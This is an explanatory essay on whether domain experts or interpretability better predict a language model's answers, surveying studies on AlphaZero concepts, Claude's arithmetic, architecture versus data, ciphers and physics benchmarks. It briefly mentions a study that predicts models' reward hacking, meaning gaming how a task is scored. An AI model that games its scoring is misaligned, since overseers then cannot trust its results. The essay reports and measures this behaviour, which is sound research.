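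It is harder to test how knowledge carries over to other prompts, because there are too many to try. Understanding the model's internals could help. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* gives the example of a feature that recognises the last token of "Eiffel Tower". Later parts of the network may look this up and produce another feature, "is in Paris". If researchers found that a model used this second feature for every question about the tower's location, they could predict its answers to many related prompts, such as which river is nearest or what language the ticket sellers speak. If the model had instead learned each phrasing separately, they would expect it to fail on unusual ones. Knowing that the tower is in Paris would not tell them how the model had learned it.

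Nardo's disclaimer, which separates a particular prompt from behaviour across all prompts, covers only part of this objection. The commenter's questions fall in between, because they concern one subject across many prompts. A geographer could help choose what to ask, and one would learn little about France from the architecture. It would be most useful to know how this particular model stores and uses its knowledge of geography.

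### Knowledge that no expert has

A trained network may contain knowledge that no expert can pass on, because people don't have it yet. The best-known demonstration uses AlphaZero, the chess program that Nardo chose as an analogy. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its network for chess ideas that human players lack. They compared the network's internal activity along strong and weaker lines of play, and looked for directions in that activity that separated the two. They kept a direction only if it was more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human games, and if examples of it could teach a weaker version of AlphaZero to play more like the stronger one.

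Four grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated these ideas, studied AlphaZero's choices, and tried again with new positions. All four did better the second time. Practice may explain some of the improvement, since there were so few players and no comparison group. The players got no names or explanations for the ideas, so they had to work out what the examples had in common.

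The study counts against Nardo's analogy in one respect. Nardo's analogy treats knowledge of chess tactics as the best guide to AlphaZero's moves, but even grandmasters missed some of them. The grandmasters' guesses improved after they studied more positions and moves, without looking at the network, although the researchers used the network to choose what they studied. It is also uncertain how much of this applies to GPT-4, because AlphaZero had no human games to imitate and so had more room to develop ideas that no person has had.

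Anthropic's researchers have traced individual computations in language models. The company's post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* explains that models learn "their own strategies to solve problems" during training, which even their developers do not understand. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One produced a rough estimate of the total, in the low nineties, and the other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. Together these give 95, the only number near the estimate that ends in 5.

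When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1. An arithmetic teacher would have predicted the answer correctly but probably given the same wrong explanation, whereas Nardo treats predicting and explaining as goals that the same knowledge serves. The traced account also suggests that if the rough estimate were ten too low, the model would answer 85, like a child who forgets to carry the 1. A teacher would probably attribute the error to carrying, although neither of the model's two paths carries anything.

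Lindsey and colleagues also found that the part of the network that combines a 6 with a 9 was active in texts that contained no explicit sum, such as a journal citation where the model had to work out a year. The commenter who asked about Paris wanted to know about this sort of carry-over. But the method traces a simplified copy of the network, so some of what it shows may be a product of the simplification, and the researchers got a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of work, so for most single prompts it is still much quicker to ask an expert.

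### The chess program and the processor

Five days after the post, in *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, Nardo gave a reason to doubt that looking inside a model is the best way to understand it, though not in reply to these comments. Everything the chess program Stockfish does depends on the processor it runs on, but studying the processor isn't necessarily the best way to understand Stockfish.

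In the notes, the processor stands for a single step of a language model, which calculates probabilities for the next token. The chess program stands for the long text the model produces by repeating this step. Nardo calls these Static GPT and Dynamic GPT, and argues that simple rules can produce very complex behaviour. Even if interpretability researchers made every step predictable, they might still not understand the text.

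Nardo had said that Nanda's blog posts would not help with the Caesar scene. When Nanda commented on these notes, he was among the readers who doubted that token deletion, the loss of old tokens from the context window, mattered for GPT-4. Nardo was tempted to defer to him, but thought people would find ways to fill a window of any size. This exchange has no bearing on whether to consult experts about a prompt.

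The processor analogy works well for the transformer as a design. The same processor can run Stockfish or a spreadsheet, and a diagram of its circuits contains nothing about chess. Similarly, an untrained transformer contains nothing about Caesar, and someone who knows only the design has no reason to expect the conspirators at the door.

The comparison with a processor works less well for a trained network, whose weights hold whatever the model has learned about Caesar. These weights are more like Stockfish's own code, and they are what interpretability researchers mostly study. Nanda told the podcast AXRP (2023), a month before Nardo's post, that he saw the core of the field as understanding "a single model checkpoint", meaning one saved copy of a network. In practice, weights are harder to read than code, because programmers write code for other people to read and nobody wrote the weights.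 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, quotes his colleague Chris Olah as saying that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built".

The toxic persona feature also suggests that single steps and long texts are more closely connected than Nardo's comparison implies. Wang and colleagues found the feature in the network's activity at individual tokens. When they strengthened it at every token, GPT-4o's answers took on the style of a comically evil character throughout.

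## How far data and expertise predict a model's answers

The commenters who argued over whether to spend 100 hours studying transformers or reading training text were relying on experience. The one who favoured reading went further than Nardo. They thought most of what they knew about transformers could really have been about recurrent networks without much harm to their understanding of GPT-3. In their view, better designs surely existed, but the current ones were so alike that their differences disappeared with enough training, and the data explained far more. For example, most answers on the internet leave out the working, so models of the time tended to leave it out too.

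In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested the claim about architecture. They trained Llama models, which are transformers, and Mamba models, which carry forward a compressed summary of the text instead of looking back at each token. They trained each model on one of three datasets: FineWeb-Edu (web pages filtered for educational value), C4 (a general sample of the web) or a version of The Pile (a mixed collection) without its copyrighted parts. They also varied the tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens, and the model size, context length and training settings. They compared more than 6,000 saved copies of models, including models that others had published.

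For each copy they related its loss on one body of text, L_x, to its loss on another text or a set of test questions, L_y. The points fell along curves of the form

L_y ≈ K · (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

where E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that training on that data allows, and K and κ are fitted numbers. A change of training text moved the models onto a different curve. A change of architecture or tokeniser hardly moved them, and the other settings made almost no difference. The table gives the average loss on five sets of test questions for models of about 420 million parameters, after about 8 billion tokens of training.

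| Training text | Mamba | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.88 | 4.04 |
| The Pile (uncopyrighted) | 4.70 | 4.68 |
| C4 | 4.75 | 4.78 |

Swapping the design changes the loss by at most 0.16, while swapping the text changes it by up to 0.87. The gap is larger on MMLU alone, where Mamba's loss on the correct answers ranges from 2.14 to 5.04 depending on the text, and the two designs never differ by more than 0.29.

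This is good evidence for Nardo's rule of thumb, but it concerns averages. Two models with the same loss can miss different questions, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues leave open whether models on the same curve also behave alike. Their own models were small and had no post-training. The tokeniser result may still be compatible with the commenter's view that tokens explain why models struggle with rhymes and puns, because the test questions cover school subjects and common sense. A tokeniser could make a model worse at puns without changing these scores.

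### Orbits without Newton

Nardo next argues that, if data matters most, knowledge of the world can stand in for knowledge of the data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined a case where the two should coincide, because a simple physical law had generated all the data. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where each planet would be next. The model's predictions for solar systems outside its training data had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. An astronomer could therefore have predicted the model's outputs almost exactly by calculating the planets' true positions.

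The researchers then checked whether the model had picked up the law behind the orbits, Newton's law of gravitation:

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

They trained it further to output the force on a planet, supplying the true force at 1 percent of the points in our solar system. It predicted the force at the other points poorly. After repeating the exercise with thousands of simulated systems, they had a program search for the formula that best fitted the model's answers. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), which doesn't include distance. The same search did find Newton's law when the forces came from a simple predictor that had the true masses, positions and velocities, so the search method works.

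A physicist would therefore have predicted the model's answers to the question it was trained on, and failed on a closely related one. Nardo's claim is about prompts, though, and this experiment involved further training. Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test with prompts alone, on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training text includes plenty of physics. Each prompt listed 450 positions of a planet and gave a number for ten of them, without mentioning that the numbers were forces. The models had to fill in the rest, and mostly did badly. The test covered only five solar systems and models from 2025, so it is weak evidence about current models.

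Part of the original failure came from the design of the model. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the model began with no idea that neighbouring bins were close together. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, fed a transformer the raw coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that it learned to cope with its own small errors. They then changed how many past positions it could see. In Newton's mechanics two are enough, if the time step Δt is short:

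r(t + Δt) ≈ 2·r(t) − r(t − Δt) − (GM · r(t) / |r(t)|³) · Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's current motion, and the last adds the pull of the sun. When the transformer was given only two positions, the researchers could read the force from its internal activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999). When it was given 100, they could read the force less well (about 0.9), but they could read the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse at 0.998. Like Kepler, who described the shape of orbits before Newton explained them, that model seemed to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue the curve. It also made better long-range predictions than the two-position model.

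Both versions learned from the same kind of orbits, so no one could have determined from the data alone which method a model had learned. This is consistent with *LLMs on the Line*, where context length had no effect. Loss measures how well a model predicts, not which method it uses, and the windows in that study were all at least 1,024 tokens long. Liu and colleagues expect the difference in method to matter most in situations unlike the training data, where curve-fitting should fail, but this remains a conjecture.

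### Likely answers and unlikely ones

The gap between the world and the data is easier to see with ordinary language models. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 tasks with a single correct answer that anyone can find by following a rule. One task was to decode a message in which every letter had been moved 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 succeeded 51 percent of the time when the message was a likely sentence and 13 percent when it was an unlikely one, although the rule was the same. On a task that involved putting a reversed list of words back in order, it scored 97 percent for likely sentences and 53 percent for unlikely ones.

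The frequency of the task also affected accuracy. GPT-4 sorted words into alphabetical order with 80 percent accuracy but reached only 32 percent in reverse alphabetical order, which is mentioned about 150 times less often in web text. But when it sorted numbers, it scored 82 percent in ascending order and 80 percent in descending order, which are mentioned about equally often.

Its mistakes followed a pattern. Where the message ended in "a bridge of their owl", GPT-4 wrote "own", and it turned "a very beige responsibility" into a big one. With a shift of ten places, which is rare online, it sometimes gave up the message altogether and produced a famous quotation. One sentence about a doctor of humanities came out as the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

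p(message | code) ∝ p(message) · p(code | message)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "own" is 1,000 times as likely as "owl" at the end of that sentence. If a model decodes the cipher unreliably, so that the letters favour "owl" by only 100 to 1, "own" is still 10 times as likely overall. If the model decodes more reliably and the letters favour "owl" by 100,000 to 1, "owl" is 100 times as likely overall.

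On unlikely messages, a cryptographer who expected GPT-4 to give the right answer would usually have been wrong. Someone with a good sense of ordinary English could have guessed many of the errors, which fits Nardo's preference for paying attention to how people write. But they would also have needed to know that GPT-4 was bad at the cipher, which they couldn't have learned from cryptography or English.

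Likelihood still affected the accuracy of OpenAI's o1-preview, even though it is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering and so should rely less on what is likely. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview. On the cipher, the model scored 92 percent on the likeliest messages and 47 percent on the least likely. It did almost as well on rare tasks as on common ones, except on harder versions, such as sorting words that all begin with "i". Even where accuracy was equal, it sometimes used more tokens on the rare task. For example, it formed acronyms from the first or the second letters of words almost perfectly, but used far more tokens for the second letters.

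A prompt can make up some of the difference. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a method in which a model writes a strategy for a type of task, then uses it as an instruction. On ciphers, the method helped most with uncommon shifts, possibly because the instructions explained what to do when a shift runs past the end of the alphabet. This supports Nardo's claim that subject knowledge helps to control a model, though here a model could supply the knowledge. However, for a shift of ten, the method raised accuracy for Llama 3.1 405B but lowered it for GPT-4o.

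### How well people foresee a model's answers

Nardo's advice also assumes that people can turn what they know into good predictions. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan asked participants to estimate how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. Participants then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers call the rule people follow in these revisions the human generalization function. They collected 18,972 examples, using questions from 79 tasks.

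Most pairs of questions chosen at random led to no revision at all. When people did revise, they did so in fairly regular ways, and BERT, a small language model from 2018, learned to predict which pairs would change their minds. Given one pair that did and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly 81 percent of the time. The researchers then used BERT's estimates of people's beliefs to score eight language models. If b is the belief that a model will answer correctly, and y is 1 when it does and 0 when it doesn't, the score for one question is

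y · b + α · (1 − y) · (1 − b)

The weight α sets the penalty for trusting a wrong answer. A person who would use a model only when at least 99 percent sure of it has an α of 99. Beliefs matched GPT-4 best when α was 1, with a score of 0.569 after rescaling, and worst when α was 99, with a score of 0.379. The result for GPT-4 is suggestive but not strong, since the best model at an α of 99 scored only 0.392 and the beliefs came from BERT, not directly from people. People who saw a large model do well on one question tended to trust it too much on others. In one case, Llama-2 70B worked out an economic quantity correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic.

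The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and had to pass only a check that they understood the task. They were not chosen for expertise in the subjects. They estimated whether a model would answer correctly, not what it would write.

He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked for predictions of the answers themselves. Their participants made economic choices, such as how much risk to take or whether to wait for a larger payment, and then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. Good predictions earned a bonus. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's. Participants also expected GPT-4o to choose as they had chosen themselves. He and colleagues describe a person's prediction as

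ρ · a + (1 − ρ) · A + r · b

where a is the person's own choice, A is the average human choice, and b is the amount by which the model's choice differs from that average. A perfect forecaster would have ρ = 0 and r = 1, and the data ruled out both values. People with more experience of AI did no better. The same experiment with other people in place of GPT-4o produced much more accurate predictions, although participants leaned on their own choices to about the same degree.

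This counts against Nardo's suggestion that social intuition is a good guide to models, but less against the advice to consult experts, because neither study compared specialists with other people. A direct test would have chemists, laypeople and interpretability researchers predict a model's answers to the same chemistry questions.

Other models may be a better source of predictions than people. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that the average behaviour of other models predicted a model's behaviour far better than the model's own account of itself, with a mean score of 0.53 over nine measures compared with 0.04. The method did especially well on general capability (0.83) and on reward hacking, or gaming the way a task is scored (0.89). It requires no knowledge of the subject and no access to the network. Its success is consistent with the finding that models trained on similar text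 end up similar. But its scores varied widely, with −0.09 on one measure, so anyone using it would have to know which kind of behaviour they were predicting.

### Whether the period has ended

Nardo expected the advice to hold from about GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.5. He took the idea of a limited period from Chris Olah's graph of how easy models are to interpret at different levels of capability. Very simple models are easy to understand. As models get stronger, they become harder to understand because their concepts are muddled, then easier again near human level, where their concepts become crisp and resemble ours. Beyond that level, they become harder to understand again as their concepts grow alien. Nardo thought that models in March 2023 were near the human-level peak, and so plausibly the most human they would ever be.

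The curve is conjectured rather than measured, and it describes the concepts inside a network. Nardo used it for a slightly different question, whether an expert's answer is a good forecast of the model's. A model with very strange concepts may still answer every exam question correctly, and someone with the answer key would predict those answers perfectly.

OpenAI's models have now passed the end of Nardo's range. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems that specialists had adapted from their research. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring fields much longer. With web access and the ability to run code, Astra got 98 percent of the final answers right, at an average cost of under three dollars per problem. Without web access it still got 92 percent, which suggests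 that it had memorised much of the literature. After the final runs, an automated check found that two problems had not fully specified their conventions, so the researchers allowed for the different conventions the models had used.

Knowing the correct answers now predicts a strong model's answers better than it did in 2023. Someone who had the correct answers to these problems would predict Astra's answer 49 times in 50, compared with about six times in seven for GPT-4 on the much easier MMLU. An expert's answers would be a less accurate guide. Suppose an expert solves 90 percent of such problems, makes mistakes independently of Astra and never gives the same wrong answer. The expert would then match Astra 0.9 · 0.98, or about 88 percent, of the time, and most of the mismatches would come from the expert's errors. A physicist from another field who could solve only a fifth of the problems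 would match Astra about 20 percent of the time. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems.

Experts can't predict a model's answer to an open problem from the correct answer, because they don't know it yet. Chandra and colleagues note that AI agents have solved important open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. In some cases the people who wrote the prompts had no formal expertise in mathematics, so they did not need specialist knowledge to direct the agents.

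For well-defined technical questions, the period when experts could stand in for the strongest models seems to have ended, about when Nardo expected. It has not ended for every model. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose weights are public, solved only 54 percent of the same physics problems, so even the correct answers would predict its output poorly. Strong models also still have weaknesses that are hard to foresee. On *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark built from physics research, GPT-5.6 Sol earned full marks on most of one group of tasks but got only two points out of six on a high-energy physics problem where DeepSeek v4 Pro got four.

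The physics problems also differ from Nardo's example because each has one correct answer. Chandra and colleagues chose such problems so that a program could check the results, and they describe them as "turn-the-crank" work that applies known techniques. The altered Caesar scene has no correct continuation, so a model cannot outdo a Shakespeare scholar by getting it right. How well the scholar can predict the model's continuation depends on how closely the model still writes like the people it learned from, and accuracy in physics does not measure that.
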